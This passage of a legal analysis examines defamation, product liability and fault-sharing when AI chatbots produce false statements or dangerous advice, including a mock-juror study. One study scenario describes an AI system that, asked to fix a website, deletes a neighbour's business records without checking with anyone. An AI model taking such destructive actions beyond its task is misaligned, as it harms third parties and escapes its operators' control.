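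Four days later, on 1 June, Berlin Regional Court II took a different view and rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search text, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Grünecker. The judges thought that users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites, for which the search company only provides the technical framework.

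Grünecker finds the Berlin approach closer to the traditional distinction in European law between authors and intermediaries. But the Berlin reasoning is weakest in a case like Munich's. Readers who think they are seeing a summary of other websites are more likely to be misled if those websites contain no such accusation.

### When a developer is a publisher in England

The UKJT asks whether a defendant participated in or authorised the publication, so a model developer is not a publisher merely because its model produced the words. To show that it is one, someone has to identify what the developer did to help communicate them.

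A company that runs its own chatbot has a weak argument that it did not participate, because it built the model and its service delivered the answer to Ana. A developer that only supplied the model to another business has a stronger one, particularly if that business wrote the instructions and controlled the website. English judges have held that purely passive carriers are not publishers. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), a judge held that Google did not publish the short extracts in its search results, because no person at the company had chosen the words. A chatbot company could use that reasoning, but it would have to explain why composing a new sentence is as passive as copying an existing one.

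A defendant can also become a publisher by leaving a statement up. In *Tamiz v Google* (2013), the Court of Appeal thought that Google might have become a publisher of defamatory comments on its blogging service after it was told about them and had time to act.

The Defamation Act 2013 adds two restrictions. The statement must have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation, so a claim like Walters's would probably fail, because the only person who read the accusation did not believe it. A court also cannot normally hear a claim against someone other than the statement's author, editor or commercial publisher if the claimant could reasonably sue one of them instead. An AI company might argue that it is none of these. But nobody else composed the accusation against Eli, so that argument may leave him with no author to sue, in which case the Act allows his claim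 to go ahead.

### Telling the company

Notice matters because it tells the company that a statement may be false. The Munich publishers sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not handle complaints at that email address, so the publishers used its online form. A search eight days after the letter still produced a similar accusation, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court was willing to consider that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but Google had received one and had not compared the Overview with its sources. The court also did not limit the duty to obvious violations, as the rules for ordinary search results do.

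In the United States, notice is one of the few ways a public figure can prove actual malice. Starbuck sent two letters to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared, but the court did not know what the letters contained. He will eventually have to show that the people responsible for the AI's output knew the statements were false or acted recklessly. At this stage, the court would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for that output.

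James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google for defamation, mainly on the grounds that it had been told about the error. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegations. He says that Google's AI described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for murder, that he complained within days, and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error. He alleges that an AI Overview repeated the life sentence in June 2026 and that another called him a former "drug-dealing kingpin" that September.

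The repeated life sentence fits his theory well. It is less clear that a complaint about one accusation gives notice of a different one. If Google learned that its system was confusing Keene with another man, it had reason to check other statements that could come from the same confusion. A complaint about a false murder conviction gives much less notice of an unrelated invention. In the record that Bot Mutiny reviewed, Google has not yet answered the amended complaint.

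Removing a false answer is harder than deleting a web page, because the model generates the text again each time. A company can filter the output, but a crude filter that blocks one person's name also blocks answers that name anyone else who shares it. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when asked to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal.

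Eli should therefore send the company Ana's question, the full answer, the date and his evidence that the answer is false. If he only complains that "your AI is lying about me", the company has little to check and could later argue that it did not know which statement he meant.

### Section 230 and the person who forwards

In American law, Section 230 can reverse the ordinary rule about repetition. It bars courts from treating a "provider or user" of an online service as the publisher of information that another content provider supplied. A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

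Ilena Rosenthal posted on internet newsgroups someone else's article accusing a doctor of stalking. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that she was a "user" and therefore immune, even though she had actively chosen to post the article and had received complaints about it. The court called some consequences of its reading troubling but thought only Congress could change them. In *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022), the New Hampshire Supreme Court applied the same protection to people who retweeted a defamatory post.

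Ana could use these decisions because she posted the accusation online but did not write it. If the AI company is the "other" content provider, Ana is immune but the company is not, because Section 230 never protects whoever created the information.

Companies may argue that they are immune too, since a model's answers come from text that other people wrote and courts have protected search engines that display extracts from websites. That argument is plausible when a chatbot accurately repeats an accusation from a newspaper, but much weaker when the chatbot invents the accusation, because no other person supplied it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 does not protect AI that generates its own content, but the Court did not decide the point. Google's three arguments in *Starbuck* did not include Section 230.

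Several objections could defeat Ana's immunity. Eli may argue that she was partly responsible for creating the answer because she typed the question. That argument would be strong if she had asked for a story in which Eli poisons a child, but it is weak if she asked only whether he was reliable, because that question contributed nothing defamatory.

Eli could also argue that the company never "provided" the answer for publication. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a federal appeals court protected a man who had forwarded an email to an online mailing list only if he could reasonably have believed that its author had sent it for publication. A chatbot answers one person in a private conversation. But AI companies invite users to copy and share answers, so Ana could reasonably think the company did not mind.

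A broader objection is that Congress wanted to protect people who pass on other people's speech, and an AI has no views that would go unheard if Ana stayed silent. A person who forwards a human's accusation also leaves the victim a human author to sue. But the lack of a human author supports Eli's case only if the company escapes liability. If the company is liable as the creator, he can sue a defendant with far more money than Ana.

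The company might describe the chatbot as Ana's writing tool, like a word processor, which would make her the author and leave her without immunity. A court should apply the same view to both the company and Ana. If the company created the accusation, Ana forwarded somebody else's information, and if Ana created it with a tool, she is responsible for it. The phrase "in whole or in part" also allows both to be creators if she asked for something defamatory. Eli would be worst off if one judge called the chatbot a tool and another called the same answer the company's information, because then he could sue neither the company nor Ana.

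On balance, the wording of Section 230 favours immunity for someone who asks an AI a neutral question and forwards the answer online unchanged. No American court appears to have ruled on this.

### A chain of four people

Suppose Ben receives Ana's message about Eli and copies it unchanged into an online forum for parents. Cara reposts it there and adds, "He went to prison for it", which is also false. Fay prints Cara's version and hands it to the committee of a holiday club, which cancels Eli's cleaning contract.

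| Person | What they did | Under the ordinary rule | In the United States, with Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Posted the chatbot's answer online | A publisher, even if she named the chatbot | Probably immune if her question was neutral |
| Ben | Copied it unchanged | A publisher | Probably immune |
| Cara | Reposted it and added the prison sentence | A publisher of both accusations | Immune for the copied words at most, not for her own |
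| Fay | Handed out a printed copy | A publisher, but perhaps privileged | Probably no immunity for paper |

Cara's immunity most clearly doesn't cover the prison sentence, because she added that information herself. It is less clear whether adding it also removes her immunity for the rest. *Barrett* left open how much a user could change and still be immune, because Rosenthal had changed nothing. Other courts ask whether the user materially contributed to what makes the text unlawful. The poisoning accusation was already defamatory before Cara touched it, so she probably keeps her immunity for those words. If the chatbot had written that police cleared Eli, and Cara had cut that sentence, her edit would have created the libel, and she should lose her immunity altogether.

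A law about online services would not usually cover Fay's paper copy. But she gave it to people with a proper interest in who cleaned the club, and American and English law both protect some communications of that kind. She could lose that protection if she knew the accusation was false or, in many American states, if she was reckless about whether it was true.

The AI company could expect people to forward an accusation like this, so section 576 may make it responsible for the copies that Ana, Ben and Cara circulated. It did not publish Cara's sentence about prison. The committee's minutes might show which accusation led the members to dismiss Eli. If they would have dismissed him for the poisoning alone, the chatbot's statement is still a cause of his loss. If they would have ignored an unproved rumour and acted only because they thought a court had convicted him, Cara's sentence caused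 the loss, and Eli's claim against the company for the contract is much weaker.

Section 230 would not protect Ana and Ben in England. Eli could sue them as well as Cara, provided that each publication caused serious harm, so a complaint would give them a strong reason to delete their posts. In the United States, Ana and Ben could probably leave their copies online even after Eli had proved to them that the accusation was false.

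## When the AI system is treated as a defective product

Dee, unlike Eli, was physically injured, and so has another route to compensation. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays if its product was defective and the defect hurt someone, even if the manufacturer was careful. Dee would not have to show that the deployer owed a duty to a child it had never heard of, or that anyone there was careless.

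The modern American rule dates from *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). A piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit a man on the head, and the California Supreme Court held the manufacturer liable without proof of negligence. The judges thought that companies selling defective products should pay for the injuries they cause, because the people injured cannot protect themselves. Six years later the same court extended the rule to bystanders, such as Dee, who never used the chatbot.

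Strict product liability is less strict than it sounds. If a single item is badly made, the manufacturer's care is irrelevant. But if the complaint is about the design, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to asking whether the company was careless. The claimant must also prove the defect and that it caused the injury. The rule applies only to products, which is a problem when the fault is in a piece of text.

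### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, and a correction in May 2026 changed it.)

The new definition of a product expressly includes software. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian about to release his own app, notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers used to dispute whether software counted. Software is now covered whether it runs on a phone or on a company's servers. A free chatbot is covered too, as long as the company supplies it in the course of business. Open-source software that people develop or supply outside any business is exempt.

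A deployer that puts its own name on a chatbot counts as its manufacturer. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Terms of use cannot exclude or limit this liability.

The start date is hard to apply to chatbots because companies update them constantly. A chatbot launched in 2024 falls under the old rules unless an update has changed it so substantially that the law treats it as a new product. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change. But a company could argue that it had already accounted for better models in its first risk assessment, which would normally stop the change from counting as substantial.

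Under the directive, only people can claim compensation, not organisations, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used solely for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Dee's burns qualify, but the nursery's missed grant does not, because it is a purely financial loss, and nor does the damage to Eli's reputation. National law still governs those two claims. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules.

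A claimant has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. This helps someone at the end of a long chain, since Dee's lawyer may need months to trace the handbook back to the chatbot. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

### When a chatbot is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The European Parliament and Council (2024) explain in the recitals, which set out their reasons, that this test is objective and concerns the public at large. Judges consider the product's presentation, its ability to keep learning and its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as when a machine operator's concentration lapses. Asking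 a chatbot about a cleaning product is well within foreseeable use.

The notice that chatbots can make mistakes is part of the product's presentation, so it may lower what users expect. But under the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so the deployer could not defend itself by showing that nobody expected the answer.

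Courts will have to decide whether one wrong answer is a defect. A bottle maker is liable for the one bottle in a million that explodes. If judges treat Ana's answer like that bottle, Dee wins, even if careful testing might have prevented only a minority of the dangerous answers. That limit on what testing could prevent could defeat her negligence claim.

The deployer will answer that the product is the single model that everybody uses, and that nobody is entitled to expect it never to make mistakes. A court that agreed would need to choose a tolerable error rate, and so would repeat much of the negligence inquiry. The recitals support higher expectations for especially dangerous products, so judges may tolerate far fewer errors about chemicals than about film trivia. Under the directive, Dee could not prove the defect merely by showing that a later model gets the ratio right.

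Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be weak for an invented or mistaken answer, because every AI company knows about this kind of error. Finland's draft law omits the defence, according to a survey of national drafts by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026).

### Getting the evidence

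Once Dee has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. She could ask the deployer for Ana's conversation and its test results on household chemicals. Under the recitals, disclosure can include documents the company has to compile for the purpose. The duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that deleted the chat on schedule has not obviously broken it. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so if Ana is not a defendant, Dee has to use national procedure to get evidence from Ana's phone.

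Dee still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume some of this in certain situations. The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

| What the court presumes | When | Would it help Dee? |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered | Yes, if the deployer withholds records it still has |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Only if she can find such a rule for general chatbots |
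| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use | Doubtful, since a wrong ratio looks just like a right one |
| Causation | The defect is proved and the damage is typical of it | Yes, for chemical burns from an over-strong mixture |
| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the point is likely | Probably the most useful of the five |

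Under the recitals, a claimant relying on the last presumption need not explain how an AI system works or why that makes causation hard to establish. She would have to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. That lower standard may not help Ana, because her difficulty is a message missing from a deleted chat, and the directive is mainly concerned with technical and scientific complexity, although its wording leaves room for other difficulties. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding language for this presumption, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits it.

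### Which countries have adopted it

The directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. Hungary's parliament adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania's did so in June 2026, and Croatia completed the process in July. The German parliament passed its act on 8 October, and Januschewsky reports that the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

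In August, Reed Smith counted twelve countries with draft laws, including Germany, and seven others that had taken early steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some of these countries may have acted since, but several will evidently be late. In a country without a new law, Dee could not normally enforce the directive against a private company. Judges would have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, and she might have a claim against the state for the delay.

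### Software is a product, but information is not

Under Recital 13, software is a product. Information "is not, however, to be considered a product", so liability does not extend to the content of digital files such as e-books. This distinction follows an earlier decision by the EU's highest court about a newspaper.

On 31 December 2016, the Austrian daily *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a herbalist priest's remedy for rheumatic pain. The remedy was grated horseradish, according to *What's the worst that could happen?* (2021), a blog post on the case. The printed instructions were to apply it for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader kept it on for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product, so the publisher was not liable without fault, according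 to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021).

In *Krone*, the judges treated the advice as a service and the newspaper as merely its medium. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *Inaccurate article in newspaper is not defective product* explains that the advice concerned neither the presentation nor the use of the newspaper, and was not one of its inherent characteristics. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note by a set of London barristers, compares *Krone* with an earlier case in which a heated mattress burned a boy during surgery. The product rules did not apply to the hospital because it had only used the mattress to provide a service. *Krone* concerned the 1985 directive, but recital 13 of the new directive contains the same idea.

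A chatbot company will argue that Ana's ratio was information and the chatbot its medium. The comparison with the *Kronen-Zeitung* is weak in one respect, because the newspaper would have been the same without the horseradish tip, whereas composing answers is what a chatbot is for. Unlike a chatbot's answers, the recital's examples are fixed content that somebody wrote and a file only stores. On this reading, the software is the product, and the wrong ratio is evidence that it does not work safely.

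The company could reasonably reply that Recital 13 describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution", and that running the chatbot did not itself hurt anyone. Dee was injured because Cara read the chatbot's text and followed it, as the reader in Austria did. The directive treats a file that controls a 3D printer as a product, which suggests that the important question is whether a machine acts on the information directly. If the chatbot had sent the ratio to an automatic dispenser, Dee's case would be much easier.

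Yet the directive does not always require a machine to act. Its recitals list traffic data supplied to a navigation system as a service that can make the system defective, although a human driver usually decides where to turn. This supports Dee's reading, which seems the better one, but no court has ruled on it under the new directive. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the first judgments to settle when software errors justify compensation.

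### Mushrooms and flight charts

In *Winter*, the mushroom encyclopedia case, an American appeals court similarly held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product. The judges feared that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas, since an honest mistake could ruin an author.

They had to distinguish several cases in which courts had held Jeppesen, a publisher of aeronautical charts, strictly liable. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), an airliner crashed while approaching Las Vegas. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side in two drawings that appeared to share a scale, but one covered fifteen miles and the other three. The printed figures were correct, but the way the chart presented them was defective. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a chart wrongly showed that an airport had a full instrument landing system.

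*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) went furthest. Jeppesen had accurately turned a government landing procedure into a chart, but the procedure was faulty, and a plane flew into a mountain. Jeppesen was still liable for its product. A deployer whose chatbot repeats a wrong ratio from a gardening forum would be in a similar position.

The *Winter* court compared a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. A chart is a technical tool that a pilot has to rely on without checking the ground below. The judges also remarked that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product. Under this reasoning, much depends on what the user asked for. Ana wanted a number to apply directly, so for her the chatbot worked more like a chart. Someone who asks it for an essay on the history of cleaning is closer to a reader of the encyclopedia. But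 pilots train to use charts for one purpose, and a deployer could reasonably object that it does not promise such precision from a general chatbot.

### The first chatbot ruling in the United States

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal case in Florida, concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including those for product liability.

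Conway treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expression in it. Garcia alleged, for example, that the app did not verify users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. Conway also allowed the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. At that stage, she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

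The ruling shows that a product liability claim over a chatbot can survive an early motion to dismiss, but Conway did not find the app defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether it was.

Dee's case fits her distinction less well. The complaint that the chatbot gave the wrong ratio is about content. Dee's lawyer would do better to challenge the design, for example by arguing that the system gives exact figures for chemicals without telling users to check the label, or that its copy button omits the warnings. Dee would then have to show that a better design would have protected her. Ben might have edited out an added line about the label, but a system that looked up the manufacturer's ratio would have put the right number into the handbook.

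### English law

England has had strict product liability since the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers "goods" and electricity. The UKJT thinks an AI system is unlikely to be covered if it is purely software. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) contrasts a smart fridge, whose built-in AI may fall within the Act, with a standalone system, which probably does not. An AI system is also not "electricity" merely because electrical processes convey its output.

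In England, Dee would therefore have to sue the deployer in negligence, even if the chatbot were plainly unsafe. Whittaker notes that the Law Commission has announced plans to review the Act, including the status of pure software. CMS's *Transposition Time* reports that Northern Ireland has to implement the new EU directive by the same deadline as the member states, so the result may already differ between a nursery in Belfast and one in Birmingham.

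### When the harm comes from a copy

Cara took the wrong ratio from a handbook, but the product rules would treat her case differently depending on how the ratio reached her.

| How the wrong ratio reaches the bucket | EU directive | England today |
|---|---|---|
| A smart dispenser mixes it automatically | The dispenser is a product, including its software | The dispenser is goods |
| The concentrate's manufacturer gives it through its own chatbot | Probably part of the concentrate's instructions for use | Probably the same |
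| A general chatbot gives it to Ana | The software is a product, but a wrong answer may not be a defect | Probably no product |
| The nursery prints it in a handbook | Information, so no product | No product |

In the second row, Dee would not need to show that software or information is a product, because instructions help determine whether the product they accompany is safe. Wrong instructions can make an otherwise good concentrate defective. In *Krone*, by contrast, the horseradish was not sold with the advice.

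The nursery is not strictly liable for its page, because it provided childcare with the help of some printed advice. Both *Krone* and the mattress case support this conclusion. The nursery can still be liable for negligence.

Editing the text does not make Ben a manufacturer, because he changed only a copy of one answer and the chatbot itself stayed the same. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. A firm that retrained a general model on cleaning forums, removed its safety limits and sold it as a cleaning adviser would probably count as a manufacturer.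 It could still escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not affected.

If the wrong ratio was a defect, it was already there when Ana received it, and printing it did not remove it. Copying an answer is also "readily predictable human behaviour", which the recitals include in foreseeable use. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when that act and the defect both caused the damage. So the deployer could not reduce what it owed Dee by pointing to the missing "outdoors only". It could still argue that the defect did not cause the damage at all, and a long chain gives it more grounds for that argument.

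The deployer can also object that the results look arbitrary. When a herbalist wrote "hours" for "minutes" in the *Kronen-Zeitung*, the newspaper was not strictly liable. If a chatbot had made the same mistake, the newspaper would still not be strictly liable, but the chatbot's maker might be. One reply is that the reasons for strict liability apply to the maker. A company with millions of users can spread the cost of its errors among them and correct the system for everyone, which a herbalist with a newspaper column cannot do.

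Responsibility is harder to assign when a person and a chatbot produce a text together, for example if Ana and the chatbot had worked out the ratio over twenty messages. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that when human and machine contributions cannot be separated, the law should stop trying to trace the cause and rely on strict liability or no-fault schemes for businesses or whole sectors. The argument is weaker in Dee's case, because the conversation and the two versions of the text prove that the chatbot supplied the number and Ben removed the warning.

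That separation can also defeat the product claim. If the chatbot's ratio had been right for a patio and harmful only indoors, its original answer, which included the warning, would have been safe, and Dee would have only negligence claims against Ben, Cara and the nursery.

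## Dividing the loss among the people in the chain

Dee may win against several defendants at once, and the court must then decide how much each pays. In England a judge does this. In most American states, jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault and the judge converts the percentages into dollar amounts.

Suppose Dee's loss is 100,000 and one company both built and runs the chatbot. A juror puts 20% of the fault on the AI system, 10% on the developer, 5% on Ana, 15% on Ben and 50% on the nursery. The nursery's share includes Cara's, because the nursery is vicariously liable for her. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court added the two.

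The juror then learns that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, so the juror must reassign its 20 points. The juror could give them all to the developer, or divide them among the other four in proportion to their existing shares.

| | First verdict | AI's share moves to the developer | AI's share is spread in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 20% | – | – |
| Developer | 10% | 30% | 12.5% |
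| Ana | 5% | 5% | 6.25% |
| Ben | 15% | 15% | 18.75% |
| Nursery | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |

The argument for the middle column is that if a human assistant at the company had given Ana the wrong ratio, the company would have been liable for the assistant's entire share. It seems odd for the company to pay less because it uses software instead. But the UKJT rejects vicarious liability for AI, and a developer that tested its model carefully may have done nothing wrong.

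The last column treats the AI like a wrongdoer who has gone bankrupt or disappeared. In the California case *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), some of the people at fault could not pay. The court divided their share between the two who could pay, in proportion to each one's fault, so shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%.

The juror would do better to ask what the 20% stood for. If the juror meant that the company should have caught the error in testing, the 20% reflects the company's own carelessness and belongs in the company's share. If the juror meant only that the chatbot got a number wrong, the 20% is not legal fault, so it should be removed and the other shares increased in proportion.

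A developer sued in California would struggle to argue that the AI should bear its own share of the loss. The section that bars the autonomy defence, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets defendants blame another "person or entity", but a chatbot is legally neither.

### When Ben cannot pay

How much money Dee receives depends on whether the defendants can pay, as well as on their percentages of fault. Under several liability, each defendant owes only their own share, and Dee bears the loss if one of them cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from any one of them. In some American states, only a defendant above a set share of the fault, often 50% or 51%, can be made to pay the others' shares.

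Here is what Dee recovers if Ben has no money and everyone else can pay.

| Rule | AI's share moves to the developer | AI's share is spread in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 85,000 | 81,250 |
| Joint and several, but only for a defendant with at least 51% | 85,000 | 100,000 |
| Joint and several liability | 100,000 | 100,000 |

In the middle row, if the developer takes the AI's share, the nursery has 50% of the fault, one point short of having to pay Ben's share. If the juror spreads the AI's share, the nursery has 62.5% and Dee can collect the full sum from it. Dee might also get the full sum under any of these rules if a court found that Ben was acting on the nursery's behalf, since the nursery would then answer for his 15% as it does for Cara's.

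Several liability hurts her far more if the nursery can't pay either. She would recover 35,000 from the developer and Ana in the first column but only 18,750 in the second.

English law generally makes people who cause the same indivisible injury jointly and severally liable, so each can be made to pay for all of it. The EU's new product liability directive does the same for companies responsible for the same defective product. This protects an injured person who did nothing wrong from bearing the share of a defendant who can't pay, as they would under several liability. The usual objection is that someone with 1% of the fault can end up paying for someone with 98%.

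A defendant who has paid more than their share can claim the excess from the others, which is called a contribution claim. Suppose the nursery has paid Dee all 100,000 and the developer's share is 30%. The nursery can claim 30,000 from the developer and 5,000 from Ana. If it has to cover Ben's share alone, it bears 65,000. If the court spreads Ben's share as the California court did, the nursery bears about 58,800, the developer 35,300 and Ana 5,900. If the juror had spread the AI's share too, the developer would pay only about 15,400 and the nursery 76,900. So under joint and several liability, the dispute over the AI's share is between the developer and the nursery and doesn't affect Dee.

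In England, contribution claims fall under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, note that the hospital that cannot blame the maker of its diagnostic tool could still seek a contribution from that maker, unless their contract prevents or limits this. The nursery has no such contract with the chatbot company, but it can claim only from someone who was also liable to Dee. If the company owed Dee no duty, the nursery recovers nothing from it.

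### A victim who is partly to blame

"Contributory negligence" means different things in different places. In a few American states, including Maryland, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. In England, the victim's fault only reduces the damages. Most American states use some form of comparative fault, which also reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault, but in many of them a victim whose fault reaches 50% or 51% recovers nothing.

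In the version where the mixture injures Cara, she carried on despite her stinging eyes. If she loses 100,000 and her share of the fault is 20%, she recovers 80,000 in England and in most American states, and nothing in Maryland. If her share is 50%, she recovers 50,000 in California, which has no cut-off, and nothing in Tennessee. These figures ignore the special compensation schemes for injuries at work.

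According to the UKJT's final statement, which Pinsent Masons quotes, English judges reduce a victim's award based on both how much the victim was at fault and how far that fault contributed to the harm. In the statement's example, as Mishcon de Reya describe it, a driver follows an AI-planned route across soft tidal sands despite knowing that the route is dangerous, and the car gets stuck.

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect two facts to matter most: whether the user was a business, and how far they checked the output. Both would count against the nursery if it sued over the missed childcare grant, because it is a business and could have looked up the closing date. Neither fact helps much in assessing Cara's position, because she used a handbook and did not know there was any AI output to check.

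### How mock jurors reassigned the AI's share

Nguyen and colleagues studied what people do with the AI's share in an experiment published in November 2026. They registered their predictions beforehand and recruited 199 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants first learned simple versions of the tests for carelessness, factual causation and foreseeability.

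Each participant judged two of four stories, all ending in a loss of $100,000.

| Story | What happened | Verdicts that put some fault on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice and posted the recordings, and a scammer used one to trick her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man passed on a chatbot's diet with its kidney warning and added his own advice to fast, and his friend ignored the warning | 9.5% |
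| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded an unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
| Data loss | An AI system, asked to fix a restaurant's slow website, deleted a neighbour's business records | 37.1% |

The weight-loss story is a short chain of reuse. The forwarder named the AI and kept its warning, and the harm came from what he added. On average, participants assigned 64% of the fault to the friend who ignored the warning.

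In the first phase of the experiment, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided it again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money. Two-thirds of them learned a rule with a cliff, a point at which one more percentage point of fault changes the payment abruptly. The cliff rules were joint and several liability, the rule that bars a victim with any fault from recovering, and a version of each with a threshold of 50% or 51%. The other third learned only rules without a cliff. A calculator on the screen showed everyone what each defendant would owe.

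Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI in at least one. People who attributed more of a mind to AI systems, rating them as better at planning or more capable of feeling pain, were barely more likely to blame them. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault in the data-loss story because it had deleted the records "without checking with anyone first".

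Nguyen and colleagues report that some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of these verdicts. The range is wide because they measured this in two ways. Three participants began with the same division for the leaked manuscript: 10% on the victim, 40% on the company, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI. When the AI was excluded, one gave its whole share to the company. Another raised the other shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third chose 25%, 30% and 45%, which left the company with less fault than before.

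If the company ought to absorb the AI's entire share, the last two people both shifted blame away from the company, as happened in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). If the neutral choice is to spread the AI's share in proportion, only the third person shifted blame away from the company, as happened in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The second standard can't be applied to the other two verdicts, which had put all the fault on the AI. The juror in Dee's case who spreads the AI's 20 points would count towards the 73% but not the 27%.

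The lower figure is better evidence that people treat victims and users harshly, because the higher one depends on an assumption about who should carry the AI's share. Even the lower figure may partly reflect second thoughts that had nothing to do with the AI, because no comparison group simply divided the fault twice.

Learning about a cliff changed few verdicts. Among people who had learned a cliff rule, 10 of 258 verdicts moved across the cliff, nine in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, 3 of 131 verdicts crossed the same points. No single rule had a clear effect, but across all four rules combined, the chance of a verdict on the victim's side of the cliff rose by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6.

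The people who did cross rarely admitted that money had influenced them. One raised the company's fault from 10% to 51% and justified this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which was not in the story. Another cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to be paid, and called it "a small adjustment".

### The proposal that came out of the experiment

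Nguyen and colleagues propose that states make an exception for generative AI. If several people carelessly deployed or used such a system and together caused one indivisible harm, each should be jointly and severally liable. The victim would then lose no money when jurors shifted blame from the AI to its user, even if the user had none to pay. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for harm from hazardous substances. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the rule could be hard on small AI companies and that it would not help victims when jurors shift the blame to them. In 23 of the 97 verdicts, jurors shifted blame to the victim but not to the user.

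The exception would help Dee less than it seems to, because it covers people who deployed or used an AI system, which means the developer and Ana. Ben and the nursery used text without knowing where it came from. Dee needs protection because Ben can't pay, but under this wording his share might fall outside the rule.

The experiment also does not show that jurors would apply the rule without bending the facts. Its estimates are imprecise, and for the rule with a 51% threshold they are compatible with anything from a small drop in victim-friendly verdicts to a rise of nearly 15 points. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of real verdicts which found that juries were less likely to assign victims more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so would leave the victims with no compensation, though it could not prove that the rule was the reason.

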